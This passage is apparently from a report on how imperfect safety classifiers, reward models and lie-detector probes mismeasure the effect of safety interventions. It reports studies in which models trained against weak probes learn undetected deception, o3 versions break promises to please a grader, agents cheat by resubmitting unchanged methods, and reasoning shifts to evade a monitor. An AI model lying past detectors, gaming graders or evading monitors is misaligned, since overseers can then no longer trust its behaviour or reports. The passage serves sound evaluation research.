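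In the example, TPR / FPR is 18. When 10% of responses are harmful, the overall odds of harm are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 2 to 1 among flagged responses, so 67% of them are harmful. If the overall harmful share halves to 5%, the overall odds are 1 to 19 and the odds among flagged responses are 18 to 19, so 49% of flagged responses are harmful. The harmful share among unflagged responses also falls, from 1.2% to 0.6%. The fourth criterion requires both shares to stay the same.

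The conflict disappears only if the classifier makes no mistakes. The harmful share among flagged responses depends on p unless FPR is 0, and the harmful share among unflagged responses depends on p unless TPR is 1. So every imperfect classifier with stable error rates and TPR above FPR fails the fourth criterion when an intervention changes p.

Such a classifier still satisfies Prentice's definition of a surrogate, which requires the intervention to affect S if and only if it affects Y, because the flagged share changes exactly when p does. The same is true of a score with many values. If harmful and harmless responses have different score distributions, and neither distribution changes, the overall distribution can change only when the proportion of harmful responses does. A serviceable classifier can therefore fail the fourth criterion, which is sufficient to meet the definition but not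 necessary.

The estimate also depends on the assumption. Suppose the flag rate falls from 13.5% to 9.25%. If error rates are stable, the rate of harmful responses has fallen by 4.25 / 0.85 = 5 percentage points. If the fourth criterion holds instead, each flag removed corresponds to a response whose chance of being harmful falls from 66.7% to 1.2%, so the rate has fallen by only about 2.8 points. Both assumptions fit the old version's labels and the new version's flags.

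Landesberg and Narayan's conversion from scores to labels has the same problem. If a team learned the conversion from flags alone on the old version, and harm then halved while error rates stayed the same, the conversion would predict 7.2% harmful responses instead of 5%, giving a mean residual of −0.022. A failed check of the mean residual therefore does not prove that error rates have changed.

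*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favours assuming stable error rates when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled data and the new data. In a simulation with stable error rates, the paper's correction was unbiased, while methods that assumed a stable relation from score to label were biased. This result follows from algebra and doesn't show whether real interventions keep the error rates stable.

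Some interventions satisfy the fourth criterion but change the classifier's error rates. For example, a filter that blocks every flagged response leaves the unflagged responses unchanged, and 1.2% of them are harmful. The fourth criterion therefore holds for every response that users see. But the true-positive rate among those responses is zero, because none of them are flagged.

### When an intervention is likely to change the error rates

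Unstable errors can distort an estimate much more than ordinary shrinkage does. Nab and colleagues also simulated the iron trial with the inaccurate blood test used only in the treated group. The estimated effect rose from 6.9 to 13.3 because the 5% error applied to the whole haemoglobin level, about 120 grams per litre, and not just to the effect. A test for no effect gave a false alarm 48% of the time instead of 5%.

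Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal with real language models. He had two AI judges mark answers from the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The same judges marked both models, yet one judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other's was 0.18 and 0.53. These are unrelated models judged on accuracy, so the errors may differ more than they would between two versions of one model.

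In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate, yet both judges scored Gemma lower, by a statistically significant 4.6 and 3.8 points. The difference in J between the models was not significant for either judge. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J as a warning sign but cautions that a small difference doesn't establish that errors are stable.

If TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.88 and FPR falls from 0.05 to 0.03, their difference, J, stays at 0.85. The flagged share still falls by 2 percentage points even if behavior has not changed, and dividing by J makes this look like a 2.4-point fall in harm. A classifier that gives slightly lower scores to everything the new version writes would produce this pattern, so a team has to compare each rate separately across versions.

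Changes in style, like the polite model's, are the most obvious danger for safety interventions, but changes in length matter too. Landesberg and Narayan report that AI judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality, and that including length in their conversion made their model rankings more accurate. An intervention that makes answers longer could therefore raise such a judge's safety scores without making the answers safer.

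A change in language or dialect can affect both error rates. A classifier that was trained mostly on English may miss threats in another language. It may also flag harmless expressions in a dialect that was rare in its training data. Fine-tuning a model on text from one region could change how often it writes in such a dialect, and so change the share of its outputs that are flagged, even if the model does the same amount of harm.

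A classifier that flags refusals can understate an improvement. Suppose an intervention turns 50 of the 100 harmful responses in every 1,000 into refusals, and the classifier flags half of the refusals because they repeat words from the request. It now flags 45 harmful responses, 25 refusals and 45 other harmless responses, or 11.5% of all responses. The number of flagged responses has fallen by only 15%, although the number of harmful responses has halved.

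Heavy editing or steering can damage a model so badly that it writes only degenerate text, such as endless repetition. The classifier may score such text unpredictably, since its training data probably contained little like it. But the classifier may also correctly score the text as harmless, in which case the team needs a separate measure of usefulness to discover that the model no longer works.

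Stable error rates are more plausible when an intervention changes how often harmful responses occur but not what they are like. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed may come close to this. A rule that replaces a random share of responses with a fixed refusal may too, if the team checks how the classifier scores that refusal. Filtering training data is harder to judge. Removing all harmful examples might leave the mix of harmful responses unchanged, but if the team uses a classifier to find the examples, the ones it misses stay in the data. The model may then learn to produce the kind of harm that the classifier is worst at detecting. Training directly against the classifier's score carries a greater risk of this.

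A team can look for warning signs without labels by comparing the two versions' response lengths, languages, refusal rates and common phrases. Large differences are a reason to distrust the change in flags. Small differences are only weak reassurance, because harmful content can become subtler without changing any of these measures. With trusted labels from both versions, the team can estimate the two error rates directly and correct the result. Research on toxicity classifiers is a good place to look for such labels, because researchers have asked human raters to judge models that the classifiers scored as less toxic.

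## Toxicity reduction checked against human raters

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used several methods to make a language model less toxic. The model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards, and it continued passages of text rather than answering questions. The researchers scored its continuations with Perspective API and also had people rate them. The raters were given nearly the same definition of toxicity that Perspective API uses, so differences in definition are unlikely to explain any disagreement between the two.

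They filtered the training data with Perspective and retrained the model. At the strictest setting, they dropped every document that scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the documents. They also filtered the output with a second classifier, based on the language model BERT. It scored up to four continuations, and they used the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. Finally, they steered the model with PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which shifts the activations away from what a small linear classifier associates with toxicity.

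By Perspective's scores, these methods greatly reduced toxicity. When the original model continued each non-toxic prompt 25 times, 44% of the prompts led to at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. The strictest data filter reduced this to 17%, the output filter alone to 5%, and the two together to 1%.

At least three people rated each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. High scores had become rare, so the researchers picked more high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to compensate. The average human rating fell along with the average Perspective score, and the versions ranked in largely the same order on both measures. Perspective scores were therefore enough to tell whether these methods reduced toxicity.

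The scores were much less reliable for individual texts. The share of continuations scoring above 0.75 that raters considered toxic fell as the interventions became stronger, and after the strongest ones most of these texts were false positives. High-scoring texts included a description of a Belgian-style beer (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95). The correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.49 for the original model to 0.17 for the two filters combined, even though the average scores and average ratings still moved together across versions.

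### How much of this follows from lower toxicity

By Bayes' rule, as toxicity becomes rarer, a larger share of a classifier's flags are false, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose 10% of the original model's texts are toxic, as are 80% of its high-scoring texts. If an intervention cuts toxicity fourfold, to 2.5%, only 48% of high-scoring texts will be toxic, so most high scores will be false positives. If it cuts toxicity to 1%, only 27% will be toxic. A fourfold reduction is plausible. In a smaller experiment with tweets as prompts, average human ratings fell by about that much, from about 0.10 to 0.03, after the strictest data filter.

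Lower toxicity could therefore account for much of the rise in false positives. But the error rates probably changed too, because the number of flags fell further than it would have at stable rates. If flags were spread evenly over the prompts, the fall from 44% to 1% of prompts would mean that the flagged share of single continuations fell from 2.3% to 0.04%. If even a tenth of the original flags were false, a stable false-positive rate would have kept the flagged share at about 0.2%. Unless the remaining flags were concentrated on a few prompts, the false-positive rate must have fallen. This is not surprising, because both filters discard harmless text that looks toxic to a classifier.

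A lower false-positive rate would by itself make a high score more trustworthy. If most high scores were still false despite a lower rate, either toxicity fell even further than in the example or Perspective missed more of the toxic texts that remained. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. To estimate the true-positive rate, the researchers would need to know how many toxic texts received low scores, and only about 105 of the 300 texts for each version came from the lowest quarter of the score range. One toxic text more or less among 105 changes the estimate for that range by about one percentage point, which may be as large as the entire remaining toxicity rate. At the top of the range, the version with all three interventions had only three texts to rate.

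The words in the flagged texts also suggest that lower toxicity was not the only cause. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and this share rose to 30.2% after the strictest data filter. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

Lower toxicity alone can raise the share of flagged texts that contain such a word, because false positives then make up a larger fraction of the flags. But if the kinds of text flagged correctly and incorrectly had stayed the same, the share could have reached 30.2% only if fewer than about 14% of the original flags were false. A rate that low is unlikely, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong about nearly half of the texts that score just above 0.5.

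Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in African-American English and in white-aligned English as prompts. After the strictest data filter, 22% of the African-American English prompts led to at least one flagged continuation, compared with 14% of the others. Raters found no such gap, with average ratings of 0.02 and 0.04. Perspective may well have created the gap, because it also scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets themselves above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others.

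The human ratings are weak evidence on this point because each average comes from 100 texts, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of about five percentage points. Perspective's figures are the share of prompts with at least one flagged continuation out of 25. If flags were spread evenly, 22% and 14% of prompts would correspond to 1.0% and 0.6% of single continuations, and 100 ratings per dialect can't show whether a gap that small is real.

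### Models that scored as safe because they produced nonsense

Steering can make a model repeat the same few words, and Welbl and colleagues discarded such texts before people rated them. This kept the ratings meaningful but also excluded a kind of failure that a toxicity classifier does not detect.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. Knowledge editing changes selected parameters of a model to alter its response to a particular input. Their main method, DINM, finds the parameters to change by comparing the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe text. They applied it to six models, using 50 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the responses.

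After ten editing steps at a fairly high learning rate, unsafe responses had almost disappeared. But Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B now produced almost nothing but repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable degeneration. Dong and colleagues use the term "pseudo-detoxification" for cases where the classifier labels responses safe because the model no longer produces meaningful text.

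Gemini correctly classified a string of repeated words as harmless. The edits therefore reduced the share of harmful responses, but they didn't produce a model that refuses harmful requests and still works.

The researchers therefore started counting failures, defined as responses that are either unsafe or repetitive, and used that count to choose new editing settings. For Mistral-7B, they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten and the number of steps from ten to two. They then edited each model for ten attacks in succession, and failures fell steadily only for Llama2-7B. The new count is a clear improvement, but it detects only extreme repetition, so other kinds of nonsense can still be counted as successes.

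Incoherent text can also make a score less safe. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) switched off internal features to stop models from refusing harmful requests. At high strength, this produced incoherent text, and a safety judge flagged some of it as unsafe.

Dong and colleagues also had two people label Qwen2-7B's responses to 100 attacks. The table gives the number of unsafe responses before and after editing, for DINM and for FT-M, a method based on fine-tuning.

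| Method, language of edit and test | Classifier | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| DINM, English | 84 → 7 | 88 → 3 |
| DINM, Chinese | 86 → 5 | 90 → 3 |
| DINM, edited in English, tested in Chinese | 86 → 3 | 90 → 2 |
| FT-M, English | 84 → 31 | 88 → 29 |
| FT-M, Chinese | 86 → 82 | 90 → 82 |
| FT-M, edited in English, tested in Chinese | 86 → 41 | 90 → 41 |

The classifier agreed with the annotators on at least 95% of responses in every condition. It got the direction of change right in all six comparisons but understated the fall in unsafe responses by 4 to 8 responses. The comparisons are not independent because they share two baselines, and the classifier undercounted unsafe responses by four in each baseline. Still, they are good evidence that the classifier can measure the effect of editing on Qwen2-7B.

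The human ratings do not validate the toxicity reduction for the other models. The researchers chose Qwen2-7B for this check because it degenerated least, so its responses were mostly coherent answers and refusals. The worst three models produced mostly repetition under the stronger edits. Labelling their responses the same way would not have helped, because a person asked whether "Car. Car. Car." is unsafe would say no, just as the classifier does, and agreement could reach 100% even if every edited model was useless. To catch this, annotators would also have to say whether each response is a sensible answer or refusal.

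Even when the text is coherent, a classifier that agrees with human raters on one model's responses may not agree with them on another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges with human labels on responses to adversarial attacks. Judges that had been reliable on one model's responses did worse on other models and defences, and often performed close to chance.

### Right on average, wrong about particular cases

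*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) compared two ways of getting a model to rewrite toxic sentences. In one, the model could rewrite the whole sentence. In the other, it received a list of the harmful words and had to change only those. Thirty-one people each compared the two rewrites for 60 sentences without knowing which method had produced which, giving 1,860 judgments.

Raters preferred free rewriting for 39 sentences and guided rewriting for 15, with no decisive preference for the other six. Free rewriting also lowered Perspective's toxicity score more, by an average of 0.53 compared with 0.42 for guided rewriting, on the 30 sentences for which Park reports scores. But the raters' preference depended strongly on how harsh the sentence was. They preferred free rewriting for 26 of the milder sentences and guided rewriting for one, while for the harsher sentences they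 preferred free rewriting for 13 and guided rewriting for 14.

GPT-4o, judging the same 60 pairs, also preferred free rewriting overall but did not reproduce this difference between mild and harsh sentences. Where both GPT-4o and the raters had a clear preference, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa about 0.07). A team could have used GPT-4o to find the better method overall, but not to decide which sentences to use it on. The sorting into mild and harsh was partly Park's own and nobody validated it, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other sentences.

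Raters were asked to consider how well a rewrite kept the original meaning as well as its toxicity. In one guided rewrite, the model replaced "dumb comment" with "thoughtful comment", which turned a criticism into praise. That change would probably improve the toxicity score, but raters preferred the free rewrite by 26 to 4. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) tested a measure that uses the original sentence and a reference rewrite as well as the output. In every language tested except English, this measure matched human toxicity ratings better than a classifier that scored only the output.

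### Judges that held up

Some recent checks of AI judges are more reassuring. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge responses from models without safety training, models with standard preference training, and models given preference training in stages. Two of the researchers then labelled 200 of the responses, half judged unsafe and half safe, without knowing which model had written them. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93%, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses that it had called safe. The paper concludes that the judge slightly understates harm for every model, and therefore understates the advantage of staged training.

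That conclusion depends on stable error rates, and "slightly" is doubtful. Thirteen of the 100 responses that the judge passed were harmful, which matters a great deal when most responses pass. On one benchmark, the judge classified 18.7% of a Llama model's responses as harmful after standard training and 5.4% after staged training. If 13% of passed responses were harmful in both cases, the true shares would be about 29% and 18%, and staged training's advantage would shrink from 13.3 to 11.4 percentage points. If the judge's true-positive rate were the same in both cases instead, the advantage would grow.

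The paper reports the judge's errors only for all versions combined, so we can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth. The direction of the difference seems to hold under either one. It would reverse only if the judge missed far more harm after staged training, for example if 5% of the responses it passed were harmful after standard training and more than 18% were harmful after staged training.

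Other judges tend to flag too much. *SARSteer* (2025) tested a steering method on models that take audio input, and people labelled 500 responses written with and without steering. The judge caught 183 of the 186 harmful responses but also flagged 43 of the 314 harmless ones. If those rates hold both with and without steering, the measured fall in harmful responses is about 15% too small. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), annotators checked a sample of 152 responses. They rated 11.3% of the responses the judge had flagged as unsafe to be safe, and disagreed with fewer than 2% of its safe verdicts.

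After OpenAI updated GPT-5, undesired responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide fell by 61% (from 23% to 9%) in automated evaluations and by 52% in clinicians' assessments. For emotional reliance on the model, the falls were 94% (from 50% to 3%) and 42%. Both methods showed improvement in both areas, but they differed on which area improved more. As with the figures for severe mental health symptoms, the two methods used different baselines, which could explain the difference.

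## When the classifier is used to train or select the model

In DeepMind's detoxification experiments, Perspective API chose the training data for the filtered models and then scored their output. Using a classifier for both makes its scores less trustworthy, even if the classifier itself stays the same. If a team changes a model for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as training on more text, the change may affect which mistakes the classifier makes, but the team has no particular reason to expect those mistakes to favour the new version. If the team instead keeps whichever version scores best, or trains the model to score better, it rewards anything that lowers the score, including output that the classifier wrongly scores as safe.

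A good correlation between score and target does not rule this out. The talk abstract *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* points out that a correlation does not show whether the target will keep improving under increasing optimization pressure, meaning a more intensive search for good scores.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a model with different settings. The true share of harmful responses is normally distributed across versions, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The classifier's estimate of each share has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimates therefore have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points, and their correlation with the true shares is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

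The lowest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning version's estimated share is about 6.3 points below average, at 3.7%. When the score and the target are jointly normal, the expected gain in the target is the correlation times the gain in the score, with each gain measured in its own standard deviations. The winner's true share is therefore 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 standard deviations below average. That is 2.3 points, which puts the true share at 7.7%, and the other 4 points of apparent improvement are error.

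| Versions to choose from | Gain in score (standard deviations) | Gain in target (standard deviations) | Estimated harmful share | True harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.9% | 7.1% |

Selecting by a mediocre score still helps here. The version that scores best out of 100 is actually safer than the average version about 96% of the time, and searching through more versions never makes the expected result worse. But the team would overstate the improvement almost threefold. Testing the chosen version on new prompts would remove only the part of that error that comes from a small sample. To find the rest, the team would need a second measure with different errors.

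Choosing from more versions can produce a worse model if the classifier's errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that for 2% of versions the classifier misses all the harm and estimates a share of zero, although these versions are as harmful as the rest on average. The correlation between score and target falls only from 0.60 to 0.52. The chance that at least one version is of this kind is 18% among 10 versions and 87% among 100, and the team will almost always choose such a version if there is one. The average true improvement is then about 1.1 points when the team chooses from 10 versions and only 0.3 points when it chooses from 100, even though the longer search gives a better score.

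*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar contrast for training. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities of its responses. If the errors in the training signal have light tails, weakening this penalty lets the best-scoring model become arbitrarily good, but if they have heavy tails, some models can score arbitrarily well while being no better than the original. Kwa and colleagues tested scoring models whose errors seemed to have light tails, but they warn that the errors of future scoring models may not.

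### Reward models and the rise and fall of true quality

The best-known measurements of this effect come from studies of reward models, which are trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer and to give that response the higher score. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model so that they could take many measurements. They used its preference labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies using either best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model towards responses that the proxy scores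 highly. Under both methods, the gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

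The normal example above explains part of this. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent normal noise, some of each gain in the proxy is noise, but the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to optimized responses becoming unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. A KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance from the original model.

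Collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy during training should also help. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results, finding that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites an analysis in which quality inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. That class can't include every case, because when errors are normally distributed, quality rises without falling.

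The amount of preference data limits how much optimization is worthwhile. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, much like the 100 versions above. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Letting K grow faster than log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

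In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the ratings in place of raters, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain closely followed √log M (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels). For the smallest proxies, log M fit about equally well, but M and √M fit much worse. Under the √log M formula, this 500-fold increase in data raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

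In both sets of experiments, the gold standard is itself a model, so the curves don't measure any difference between its scores and people's actual preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Training with a lie detector

A safety classifier can influence training less directly, by helping to label the data. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie-detecting probe this way to study whether the resulting model would become honest or learn to lie without being caught.

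DolusChat is a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each contains background facts for an assistant, a user's question, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the background facts include that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the preceding context, which makes deception unusually easy to label.

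Cundy and Gleave trained the probe on 5% of the conversations, with correct labels. For the rest, they simulated a cheap rater who prefers a convincing lie to the truth and an expensive rater who does not. The probe's only role in training the model was to flag responses for the expensive rater, who saw no others. A lie that the probe missed received a reward of +2, a truthful answer +1, and a lie that the probe caught −1. These rewards set the odds of preferring one answer to another, so a missed lie was preferred to a truthful answer 73% of the time, and a caught lie 12% of the time.

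The researchers then trained Llama models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, by two methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those that a reward model scores above the group's average. In DPO, the model learns directly from the pre-written pairs, without generating its own responses. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' responses were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

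Three of the trained models show how far the results diverged:

| Training method | Lies in the dataset that the probe caught | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% once the probe's true-positive rate fell below about 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic true-positive rates.

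The preference labels alone do not explain the 93%. With a probe that catches 57% of lies, the truthful answer is preferred in about 62% of pairs (0.57 × 0.88 + 0.43 × 0.27), so a model that could not distinguish the lies the probe catches from those it misses should have learned to tell the truth. GRPO let the model try many responses and find lies that the reward model scored highly, which were mostly lies that the probe missed. DPO gave it much less opportunity to find them. Cundy and Gleave also found that a more powerful reward model generally led to more deception, presumably because it reproduced the probe's misses more closely.

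The KL penalty mattered most when the probe was weak. When the probe's true-positive rate was about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of responses deceptive and undetected. When the true-positive rate was about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty promotes honesty here because it keeps the model close to its starting point, which was already fairly honest.

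Almost all responses from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the threshold used in its training. The scores of the model that lied 8% of the time looked much like those of honest responses. A team that counted only the probe's flags would have seen few from either model. GPT-4o's verdicts, which were not used in training, showed the difference in how often the two models lied.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

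Larger models might be better at finding deceptive responses that a probe misses, but they may also represent deception more clearly, which would make the probe more accurate. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the same procedure on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning and held the KL divergence near 0.15. With a true-positive rate of 0.99 in labelling, the share of responses that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

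The result is encouraging, but Hollinsworth and colleagues ran few experiments on the largest model, and better probes were not the only reason for the improvement. Where the probe missed more lies, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly. The larger language models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the KL limit kept them close to that starting point. The same limit would have helped keep a dishonest starting model dishonest.

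The 14% rate of undetected lies is also high enough that the probe probably caught a much smaller share of the trained model's lies than of the dataset's. The probe caught 99% of the dataset's lies at a different threshold, but to compare models, the researchers counted a response as detected only if its score passed 0.999. That threshold caught about 80% of the dataset's lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. If it had caught 80% of the trained model's lies too, the model would have lied in 70% of its responses, and the probe would have detected lies in 56%. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detected lies were broadly rare.

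False positives were a more serious practical problem. At a true-positive rate of 0.9, a probe trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful responses for a large Llama model and 1.9% for a large Qwen model. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes trained on other collections of true and false statements, the rates rose to between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. False positives also increased when the probe was trained on other models' writing and then scored the model's own. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it flagged more than half of the truthful responses at high true-positive rates.

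False positives waste the expensive raters' time during training. When the transferred Qwen probes are used for measurement, their flag rate would fall by only 23% to 47% as much as the rate of lying, even if their error rates stayed stable.

The researchers also tried rejecting every flagged response without sending any to the expensive rater, and this worked about as well in their setting. All these experiments concern lies that a reader can recognize from the conversation, and none of the models wrote out long reasoning before answering.

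### Models that follow what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to pay attention to whatever is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined this in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training.

They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented articles, memos and similar documents. For one copy, the documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

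The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In another experiment, the documents described harmless coding-style preferences. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or the company's leadership grew during training, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

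The evidence comes from one training run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues found supporting evidence in a model that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short programming tasks, that model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This problem is separate from a classifier's blind spots. If a test makes it obvious that honesty is being graded, a model of this kind may behave honestly during the test but differently in ordinary use. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would then measure a low rate of dishonesty on the test. This could happen even if the developers never used the test in training.

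### Which other measures improved

A direct way to check whether optimization has improved more than the score is to use measures that did not guide it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this on a large scale. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. For each kind, five agents proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and tried to improve its results on three to five benchmarks.

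The agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements on these benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. The agents saw the names of the benchmarks but not the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and also used Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke misbehavior over several turns of conversation.

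| Measure | How the researchers used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per failure | Agents optimized their combined score | Improved for all ten failures |
| One hidden benchmark per failure | Researchers used it to choose among the leading methods | The top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten |
| Petri | Neither the agents nor the researchers selected on it | Improved for almost every failure and conversation length |
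| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Researchers reran the chosen methods on them | Gains on the hidden benchmark held, and most Petri results improved |

The researchers' later selection does not affect the hidden benchmark result, because that result is for the method that ranked first on the agents' own score. The Petri results are the strongest evidence, since nobody had used them for optimization or selection. They make it unlikely that the agents merely found flaws in particular benchmarks.

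The size of the improvements is less certain. Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after testing, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. Some agents tried to exploit this bias. Chen and colleagues identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

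Two further experiments show that whether a method looks like an improvement depends on the choice of measures. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. When the researchers required more original methods, results on the agents' own score were at least as good as before, but results on Petri were much better for power seeking and worse for flattery. Without Petri, the more original method for reducing flattery would have looked at least as good as the earlier one.

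In a later trial, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time optimizing the Petri score itself. The best of more than 50 attempts reached 65%, close to the released model's 72%. This is weaker evidence of safety than the earlier Petri results, because the agents used Petri to guide their work.

### Training on a proxy or keeping it in reserve

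Researchers disagree about whether to train on a good indicator of safety or save it for testing. Cundy and Gleave grant that it generally seems unwise to optimize a model against a measure used to monitor it. They cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized a model when its written reasoning included plans to cheat, and the reasoning changed to avoid setting off the monitor. In Cundy and Gleave's own experiments, however, training with an accurate probe and a strong KL penalty produced mostly honest models.

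People who favour training on such indicators point out that a test only filters the models a developer manages to produce. If training on the indicator makes many more of those models safe, the developer may come out ahead even though the test has become less informative. Bayes' rule gives the trade-off:

odds that a passing model is safe = (share of safe models that pass / share of unsafe models that pass) × odds that a model is safe before the test

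Suppose a training method produces a safe model 20% of the time, and a test kept out of training passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Passing raises the odds that a model is safe from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. Now suppose the developer trains on the test, after which 99% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones pass. If training on the test also raises the share of safe models to 50%, a passing model has only a 52% chance of being safe, and the developer should have kept the test out of training. If it raises the share to 80%, the chance is 81%, and training on the test was the better choice. The two approaches are equal when training on the test raises the share of safe models to about two thirds.

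With the reserved test, only 26% of models pass, so the developer must pay for about four training runs on average to get one that does. A company that can afford only one run may care more about improving its first attempt. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, which makes the reserved test look better than it is. Runs by one team share methods and assumptions, so several failures in a row suggest that the chance of a safe model was below 20% to begin with.

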